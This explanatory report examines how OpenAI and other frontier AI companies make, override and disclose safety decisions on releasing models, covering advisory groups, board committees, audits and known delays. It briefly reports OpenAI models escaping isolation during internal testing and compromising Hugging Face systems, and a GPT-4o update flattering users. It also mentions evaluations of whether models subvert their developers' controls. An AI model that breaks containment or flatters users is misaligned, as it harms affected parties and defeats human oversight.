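# Transparency of Safety Decisions at Frontier AI Companies: Board Overrides and External Audits

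## Who makes safety decisions at a frontier AI company, and what counts as an override?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For every new model, such a company makes safety decisions about whether to train, use internally, release, restrict, delay or withdraw it, given its risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, deals with risks of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

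Companies publish two main kinds of document about safety decisions. A safety framework contains the company's rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. A system card is released with a particular model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers of both can usually tell what the company decided, but seldom whether the staff who studied the risks agreed, whether an executive overruled them, or whether the board of directors considered the decision at all.

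### One release, step by step

Imagine a company that has finished training a model and wants to launch it on 1 March.

Testers first run automated tests of dangerous abilities, such as how far the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The model scores above a warning level the company chose in advance. Biologists then try the model on realistic tasks and conclude that the warning was right. The testers write up these results, and colleagues write another report on the safeguards, mainly a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

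Both reports go to an internal advisory group of senior staff from several departments. The group can back the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. In this case, it finds the filter too easy to trick and recommends delaying the launch six weeks while engineers fix it.

The group only advises, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive is also thinking about a competitor that is about to launch and a large customer that is waiting, and may sincerely believe that closer monitoring of users will catch what the filter misses. The chief executive orders the launch to go ahead on 1 March as planned.

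The board of directors sits above the chief executive. A board committee that monitors safety receives a briefing and can ask for the papers. It can then let the launch stand or, if the company's rules give it the power, reverse the decision.

This chain broadly follows OpenAI's framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details may change. Other companies divide the roles differently, and outsiders cannot always tell how. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which assesses companies' safety practices, recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority.

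How a board uses its power depends partly on whom it answers to. Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) that the board of a venture-backed start-up answers to the stockholders, and that investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. Some AI companies have chosen other forms. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company. Neither form gives the public a right to read the board's papers. OpenAI uses both forms. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation's safety committee oversees safety practices at both organisations.

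### Overrides, bypasses and agreed delays

An override occurs when a person or body with authority departs from another's safety recommendation or decision. In the imagined case, the chief executive overrode the advisory group. If the board committee then orders the company to wait the six weeks, the board has overridden the chief executive.

Executives who overrule their safety advisers are under direct commercial pressure, and they are setting aside the judgement of people whose job was to study the risk. A board that overrules executives is acting as the company's last internal check. A long run of releases without a board override is hard to interpret, because it is equally consistent with executives deciding well and with the board deferring to them.

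An override can also be cautious, as when a chief executive holds back a model that the advisers had cleared. People disagree about whether executives should have this power. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take it away from its leadership. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside auditors on grounds that also give a reason to distrust executive overrides. They point out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. But somebody has to make the final decision, and a committee with a veto could block a launch by never finishing its review. OpenAI addresses that concern when it says that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

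A bypass is a decision made without a safety review that the company's own rules required. If the product team had switched the model on for a few customers in February, before the advisory group met, that would have been a bypass rather than an override, because the group had not yet recommended anything. An investigator looking into an override should find a recommendation on file that conflicts with the decision, but a bypass may leave no such record.

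Whether a skipped review counts as a bypass depends on the company's rules. OpenAI's rules allow its leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. A release decided this way might contradict no recommendation and break no rule, so it would be neither an override nor a bypass, but outsiders would presumably still want to know about it.

Sometimes everyone agrees on a delay. If the imagined chief executive accepts the advice and waits, the launch slips by six weeks and no one has overruled anyone. When OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) in August 2026, eWeek described the purpose as stronger safeguards and mentioned no dispute. News of a delay is therefore weak evidence of an override, because it shows that the company waited but not who wanted to wait.

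Not every clash between a board and a chief executive counts as an override, either. Fan and Nguyen recount that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but did not announce that it was reversing a decision about a model. The episode is still relevant because it shows that a board can face serious consequences for using a power it formally holds.

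Some kinds of influence fit none of these terms. Brundage and colleagues mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Advisers who have learnt which recommendations the chief executive rejects may also stop making them, in which case a count of overrides at that company would be zero.

### Four levels of disclosure

Calling a company "transparent" about an override can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four levels of disclosure.

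| Level | What outsiders learn | In the imagined release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Power | Who may overrule whom | The chief executive may reject the advisory group's recommendation |
| 2. Use | Whether anyone overruled anyone over a particular model | The chief executive rejected the recommendation to wait six weeks |
| 3. Reasons | Why the decision-maker departed from the advice | The chief executive thought closer monitoring would make up for the weak filter |
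| 4. Evidence | The material behind the advice and the decision | The test reports, the recommendation, any dissent and the record of the decision |

Level 2 includes stating, for each model, that no override took place. This disclosure is useful because if a company has never promised to report overrides, readers can't tell from its silence whether there were any.

Level 3 is easy to confuse with the more common practice of publishing reasons for releasing a model. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish its reasoning for deployment decisions on major launches, with redactions where necessary. The imagined company could fully keep a promise like that by explaining why it considers monitoring adequate, without ever mentioning that its own advisers had recommended waiting. Readers would have the company's reasons for the launch but would still be at level 1 on the override.

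It also matters who receives the information. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI adds that it records a justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A written record of an override can therefore exist, and some staff can see part of it, while the public knows only that overrides are possible. An auditor or a regulator might have any level of access in between.

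### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and investigation

When asked about their safety decisions, companies often point to outside scrutiny. This term covers several different activities, and people use their names loosely.

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company tests a model or safeguard. For example, six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, are to spend four months inside OpenAI. Their task, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

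In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a particular safeguard fail. They can be staff or outsiders, so some red teaming is also third-party evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from the work of experts who try a model on tasks from their own field to judge how much it helps. In one red-teaming exercise, OpenAI worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to stress-test OpenAI's monitors, the systems meant to detect a model misbehaving, according to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

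A third-party audit is an outside check of a company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The criteria distinguish an auditor, who must conclude whether the company did what it claimed or met a standard, from an evaluator, who may explore and report whatever turns up. OpenAI already undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accounting firm examines whether a company's controls over things like data security worked over a period of months. Because these audits concern information security, passing one is no evidence about how the company decides on a release.

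Internal audit is a check by company staff who are independent of the teams they examine and who report to the board. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's governance framework is ongoing legal and compliance reviews, together with an assessment of the framework at least once every twelve months. The company's legal function oversees the updates, and material changes go to the board's safety committee, but the framework does not require reviewers to be independent of the teams they review.

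An incident investigation traces something that has gone wrong back to its cause. OpenAI carried one out after its models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on the findings. An investigator may well find an override or a bypass, but a poor decision that happens to do no harm will not trigger an investigation.

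### Why testing a model does not check the decision about it

In the imagined release, an outside laboratory could also test the model in February and find the same weakness in the filter that the company's own testers found. Its report could be accurate, and the company could print a summary in the system card. But the laboratory would not know that the chief executive overrode the advisers' recommendation to wait, and its report would read the same if the chief executive had agreed to wait.

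The decision also depends on judgements that test results can't settle, such as how much remaining risk is acceptable and whether monitoring can substitute for a better filter. OpenAI's advisers also consider the baseline risk from other developers' models. Two companies with identical test results could therefore decide differently, one launching and the other waiting, without either having misread the tests.

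Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by only part of it. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point. For many risks, it says, a company's working habits matter as much as the model does, including whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. It adds that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, when the company might already have decided to use the model internally and been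 doing so for a long while.

Some outside assessments have begun to cover companies' internal practices. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies instead of single models and used non-public information about how they ran and monitored AI internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which checks the evidence that feeds into safety decisions. Apollo Research has proposed assessments of whole training runs that could include how the developer responded to warning signs, which would reveal more about the company's decisions than testing the finished model can. Its current pilot is narrower. The four claims it will examine, which Mowshowitz reproduces, all concern whether models subvert their developers and whether anyone could detect it, not what executives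 did with the advice they received.

Tests still put some pressure on decisions. If a company announces that its safeguards are sufficient and an outside team defeats them in an afternoon, readers have good reason to doubt the launch. Brundage and colleagues also point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. To tell whether findings influenced a given launch, an outsider would need to see what the advisers recommended and what the chief executive did next.

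## Who can overrule whom under the companies' written rules?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI first put this arrangement in writing in December 2023 and has kept it through a rewrite of its safety framework and a corporate restructuring. Over the same period, it has changed how much information the board receives without requesting it, which directors can stop a release, and who outside the company can enforce that power. OpenAI's published rules don't require it to announce when one body overrules another.

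OpenAI has issued several dated versions of its rules, and two state attorneys general negotiated some of the terms.

### The December 2023 framework

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's dismissal and return. Under the framework, a Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the executives and the board. The SAG assessed each case, and its chair sent the case to the executives, with draft next steps and the reasons for them, and shared it with the board. The executives made the final decision, but the board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

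A board can only reverse a decision it knows about. Under the 2023 rules, directors were to receive documentation without having to ask for it. OpenAI also promised to document reports and decisions and to make them visible to the board and, with redactions, to staff, but the public had no right to see them. Directors would therefore already have had the SAG's advice if the chief executive rejected it.

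The 2023 framework also set ceilings on risk. The Preparedness team scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in every risk category. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Releasing a model with a score of high would therefore break the rule no matter who approved it. But OpenAI could change a score, or the framework itself, through the same process as every other decision, in which the executives had the final say unless the board overruled them.

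### What changed in April 2025

The board kept its power over executives in the second version of OpenAI's framework, which was still the published one in September 2026. An appendix on decision-making repeats the 2023 sentence about reversing decisions and adds that the SSC can review decisions and demand reports. The introduction says that leadership "can approve or reject" the SAG's recommendations and that the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions the leadership's final decisions but not the board, so someone who read only the introduction and the announcement might think the board had lost its power. Two months before the second version, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had also said the SSC could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

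On paper, the board lost access to information. The 2025 version contains no monthly report to directors and no promise to send them documentation without being asked. The SAG's chair no longer has to copy each case to them, and OpenAI dropped a commitment to consult the board when choosing the SAG's members. The SSC still has "visibility into processes", but when it has to request a document, it must first suspect that the document matters. OpenAI may well have continued the old practices in private.

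The record-keeping rule also became narrower. In 2023 OpenAI committed to documenting "reports and decisions" in general. In 2025 it committed to documenting the reports that reach the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. The framework contains no similar commitment for executives, so if the chief executive rejects a recommendation, the rules require a record of the recommendation but not of the reasons for rejecting it.

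OpenAI replaced the fixed ceilings with a judgement. It can release a model that reaches High capability, the lower of two remaining thresholds, once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG assesses whether they do, and the executives decide whether to accept the remaining risk. There is a reasonable case for this change, since a dangerous ability matters less when a model has good safeguards, and OpenAI called its earlier practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". But outsiders have no score to compare with the decision. Honest people can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently", and a chief executive can overrule the SAG on that point without breaking a rule.

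That also limits the framework's complaints procedure. Employees can report possible violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate them. But the framework permits overrides, so an employee who objected to one would have no violation to report unless something else had gone wrong.

The SAG depends on the OpenAI leaders it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and pick the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model.

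The question of coverage matters for bypasses, because nobody can skip a review that the rules never required. The framework covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, including important ones that only staff use
- major changes to how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it, if the earlier reports no longer apply
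- minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The last item is awkward in practice because a product team has to notice the jump in capability before it knows it needs a review.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It has no similar rule requiring executives to disclose when they release a model against the SAG's advice. Its general promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments also covers "any other context about a model's development or capabilities" that was decisive, but this phrase refers to the model and would probably not cover a disagreement among the people assessing it.

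### The agreements with Delaware and California

The power of OpenAI's board to stop a release rested on company policy until October 2025, when the company needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general objected, it kept the nonprofit in control and made a series of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments, two of which directly concern overrides.

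The first changes what the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, may take into account. On safety and security, they must disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not, for example, approve a risky launch to avoid losing revenue from a delay. They could still approve it if they believed that launching early served the mission. People at OpenAI sincerely hold such views, which makes the duty hard to enforce.

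The duty applies to directors, including Altman. But the framework also lets the chief executive delegate release decisions, and the published commitment does not mention delegates.

Under the second commitment, the SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because executives write those thresholds with the SAG's advice. If the committee could only enforce them, it could not require more safeguards when a threshold was too lax.

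The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) goes further in one respect by calling for a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a power to halt because a release can't go ahead if the committee does nothing. With only a power to halt, the committee would have to act before 1 March to stop the imagined launch.

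Outsiders can't tell how far this right extends. The California agreement ties it to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and bases the committee's powers on a board resolution of 15 September 2024. That resolution is not public, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who opposed the restructuring. In a later review, the group added that OpenAI has not published the contract either, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

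The SSC oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest measure in its published terms is halting a release. The public therefore doesn't know whether the committee could stop a training run, or order staff to stop using a model that the company has no plans to release. This gap matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing.

The agreements also involve the attorneys general, who can act if the SSC does not. They can require nonprofit directors to carry out their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that they could, in principle, intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. An override could come up at such a meeting, but the public would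 not necessarily hear of it. Not For Private Gain's point-by-point list of OpenAI's commitments includes no duty to announce that the SSC has stopped or delayed a model. The closest commitment is an annual public report on progress towards the mission.

### Who sits on the committee, and who works for it

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but its control is weaker than this suggests because the two boards have mostly the same members. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted only one Foundation director, SSC chair Zico Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

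The overlap probably does less harm to safety decisions than to other business. On safety, directors owe the same duty to the mission whichever board they are sitting on, so in theory they should reach the same decision on both. But the directors who would have to remove a colleague for neglecting safety may have agreed with that colleague at the company's last board meeting, which makes their review a weaker check than a review by someone new.

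The attorneys general anticipated part of this problem. The SSC's chair may not be a company director, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information shared with them. This restores some of the automatic flow of information that OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. However, only the chair receives it, and it covers what reaches the company's directors, not everything that reaches the chief executive.

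By late October 2026, OpenAI also had to have at least two Foundation directors, counting the chair, who were not on the company's board. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Since an observer is not a director, his appointment appears to meet the condition.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that government role, Christiano will take no part in model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI. The appointment gives the committee technical experience as well as another member, and someone who has built and tested models is better placed to notice omissions in a briefing.

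The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time on helping them oversee the company. The agreements oblige the company to supply the Foundation with the people and resources it needs, but the contract for that is also private. Without staff of its own, the SSC would have to rely largely on material from the people whose decisions it reviews. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That may read too much into his answer, since he had been asked whether the Foundation employed safety researchers. The SSC has still used its powers, and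 Kolter testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice.

The committee also faces less obvious financial pressure. At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, and that the same incentive might influence the SSC. Any gains would fund the Foundation's charitable work rather than go to its directors. But if those directors ordered a delay that cost the company a great deal, the Foundation would lose money too.

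Ordinary shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. They can't vote out members of the Foundation's board, so they can't punish Kolter or Christiano this way for stopping a release. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after the sale.

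Anthropic also uses board appointments to limit commercial pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors. This can shape how the board behaves over several years, but it is a slow way to stop a particular launch.

### The May 2026 framework, and what happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI wrote its newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European law, and it describes very little of the current chain of command. The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union as the legal entities that must comply. The board of the Irish company oversees systemic risk for European purposes. A model "may be approved" if its remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not identify who approves it or who could reverse the approval.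 For that, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

Not For Private Gain regards the newer framework as a watered-down version of the older one, noting that it omits the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The omission matters because OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks the newer framework. OpenAI (2026) anticipated this kind of criticism when it published the document, describing the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to particular legal duties. Both descriptions can be true. The cross-reference to the Preparedness Framework directs readers to the SAG's decision rights, but it is unclear whether it makes them legally binding.

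The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to publish material updates to the framework within 30 days, along with its reasons, but it doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public when executives reject the advice they receive under it.

The older framework predates the restructuring, so it still describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board and does not mention the power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. It also has no detailed standards for models at the Critical level, the higher threshold, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Until OpenAI specifies those standards, it is supposed to halt further development.

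In August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some work and announced new safeguards. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI then restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and complains that it was improvising protections it should have set out beforehand. The framework does not define what counts as specifying a standard, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the restart followed the rule.

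In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Such a rule would create a formal decision point during training, whereas the present framework concentrates on release. OpenAI would then also have to decide who could overrule whom during training.

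Meanwhile, it was unclear what remained of the Preparedness team, which was at the bottom of the original chain. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

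In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and the dispute is over whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin concluded that no single team now has the whole picture, while according to OpenAI, Jain does. The reorganisation did not necessarily break a written rule. The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team a list of duties, including the monthly report to the board, but the 2025 appendix assigns duties only to the SAG, the leadership and the board with its committee. OpenAI could therefore reorganise the people who prepare the evidence without changing the published decision process.

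The table compares the documents on the points that matter for an override.

| Document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or stop the decision | What OpenAI must record or publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Records decisions for the board and staff; no duty to publish a reversal |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board, with the SSC reviewing | Records the SAG's advice and reasons; publishes its reasoning for major deployments; no duty to publish a reversal |
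| Attorney general agreements, October 2025 | Not covered | The company, with the SSC holding an "effective approval right" | SSC | Annual public report on the mission; no known duty to announce each use of the SSC's power |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | SAG and outside experts inform the decision | Not stated; refers to the Preparedness Framework | Not stated; refers to the Preparedness Framework | Records why it accepts a model's risks; no duty to publish a reversal |

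### Should executives keep the final decision?

The Future of Life Institute's proposal to end executives' power to override the SAG is attractive because it would stop people with a launch date to meet from overruling the people who studied the risk.

There are decent reasons to leave the decision with executives. The SAG assesses a few categories of severe risk, but a release also raises questions about law, security and benefits, such as whether defenders need a model's hacking skills before attackers get something similar. Executives control the money and engineers needed to fix a weak safeguard. They are also easier to hold responsible. The board can dismiss a chief executive who orders a launch that goes badly, but a chief executive who had to follow the SAG's verdict could fairly blame the SAG.

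Giving an advisory group a veto might also change its advice. Without a veto, members can easily record a doubt because it does not by itself stop a launch. If every objection stopped a launch, colleagues would press members harder not to object, and the executives who appoint them each year could choose more agreeable people. Ending the override without changing who appoints the SAG might therefore achieve little.

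These arguments give executives good grounds for being more cautious than their advisers, and for acting quickly in an emergency without waiting for a meeting. They are much weaker as a defence of releasing a model that the advisers want to hold back, when the person deciding is under the most pressure from competitors' launches and waiting customers. OpenAI could continue to let executives delay or restrict a model on their own authority, but require the SSC's consent to release one against the SAG's advice. A deadline for the committee's answer would address the worry about endless review.

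OpenAI may already have something close to this. If the SSC's approval right covers every major release, no executive can launch a model without the committee's consent, whatever the SAG recommended. The scope of that right depends on the wording of an unpublished contract. The committee would also learn of an SAG objection only if executives passed it on or the committee asked for it.

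## What has become public about real delays, overrides and bypassed reviews?

The public knows of only a handful of occasions when someone at a frontier AI company overruled safety advice, skipped a review or held a model back. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested GPT-4 on the public before a required review. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o although some testers had doubts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) asked for two delays of models it has not named. Outsiders cannot read both a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and an executive decision rejecting it in any of the known OpenAI cases.

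### Skipped reviews and an uninformed board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was supposed to review new models before release. In one of the oldest cases, from late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it about a year and a half after the test.

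The test bypassed a review, which shows that a partner with access to a model can skip a review even if the developer's own staff would have complied with it.

The case came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her point is a good reason to count harmless bypasses. Anyone who skips a review because a model seems safe is making the judgement the review was for, with less evidence and no second opinion.

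OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified at trial that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, as Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Sam Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Toner told some of this story on a podcast in 2024, about 18 months after the launch, and testified under oath about two years later.

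OpenAI did not consult its board before launching ChatGPT, so there was no board decision to override. It isn't clear that any rule required OpenAI to ask. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, from a family of models that developers could already use, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. An executive could sincerely have thought the launch too minor to raise with the directors, but the directors could not disagree with that judgement unless someone told them about the launch. A year later, in its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI introduced a rule that the directors should receive safety documentation without having to ask for it.

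Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified by video that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Her complaint is more serious than Toner's, because a board that hears something false may think it has already done its job, when it would have known to ask if it had heard nothing.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is weaker. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion about what boards should tolerate does not help establish what Altman did.

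If Molo was right, though, the case was worse than the one in India. When an executive says that a rule does not apply, colleagues who would have insisted on a review lose their grounds for doing so, and afterwards they may not know there was a bypass to report.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo had its review.

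### The two delays that the SSC requested

In November 2025, the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. He declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025).

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified under oath that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

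Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the testimony for The Verge, wrote that the committee had "formally delayed" models. Kolter himself said "requested", and the difference affects how the two cases should be classified. The absence of pushback is consistent with either a board override or an agreed delay. Each case was an override if executives had already decided to launch and waited only because the SSC could have refused its approval, but an agreed delay if they were still deciding and thought the request sensible.

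Kolter's testimony leaves out nearly everything else an outsider would want to know:

- which models the committee delayed, when, and for how long
- what risk worried it, and what OpenAI changed before launching, if it did launch
- what the SAG had recommended
- whether the chief executive had already approved the release

The two requests came at unknown dates within a span of about two years, which began when OpenAI formed the SSC in 2024. Altman sat on the committee for the first part of that period. It is also unclear how many requests, if any, Kolter was keeping quiet about when O'Brien put his question in November 2025.

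OpenAI did announce one delay of its own during those two years. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Anyone can download the weights, or trained parameters, of such a model. Altman stressed that OpenAI could not take them back once they were out, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

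This may have been one of Kolter's two delays, in which case the public mistook the board committee's decision to hold back a model for caution on Altman's part. Otherwise, there were at least two more delays in that period that outsiders have never identified. Nothing Kolter is known to have said in court settles the question, but OpenAI could do so with a brief statement.

The informal delays are even harder to interpret. A committee whose approval the company needs can hold up a launch just by asking another question, so a count of formal requests probably understates its influence. But some of these delays may have been ordinary, such as a two-day wait while somebody finished a table of results. Not For Private Gain calls it encouraging that the committee has been able to use its powers, which seems fair. The testimony reaches the second of the four levels of disclosure, because outsiders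 now know that the committee acted, but not which models it acted on or why.

### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

OpenAI has been much more open about a launch that went wrong. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and on 2 May it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

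According to that explanation, the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the test scores and the users' reactions, and later described this as the wrong decision.

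The explanation reaches the third level of disclosure, and it took about a week. The post explains why the company launched despite some testers' doubts, but it uses only "we" and doesn't identify who made the decision.

Whether this was an override depends on how formal a recommendation has to be. The testers reported a feeling, and as far as the post shows, they did not ask anyone to delay the launch. They also weren't the SAG. Lopatto and Field report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in several teams. Most disagreements among them presumably never reach the SAG. Even a rule requiring OpenAI to disclose every rejection of the SAG's advice would not have covered this case.

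OpenAI's candour is easier to understand given that a very large number of people had already seen the flattery and users were posting screenshots of it. The company could hardly hide the failure and had something to gain by explaining it. If the testers had had the same doubts but the update had turned out fine, OpenAI would not have had this reason to mention them.

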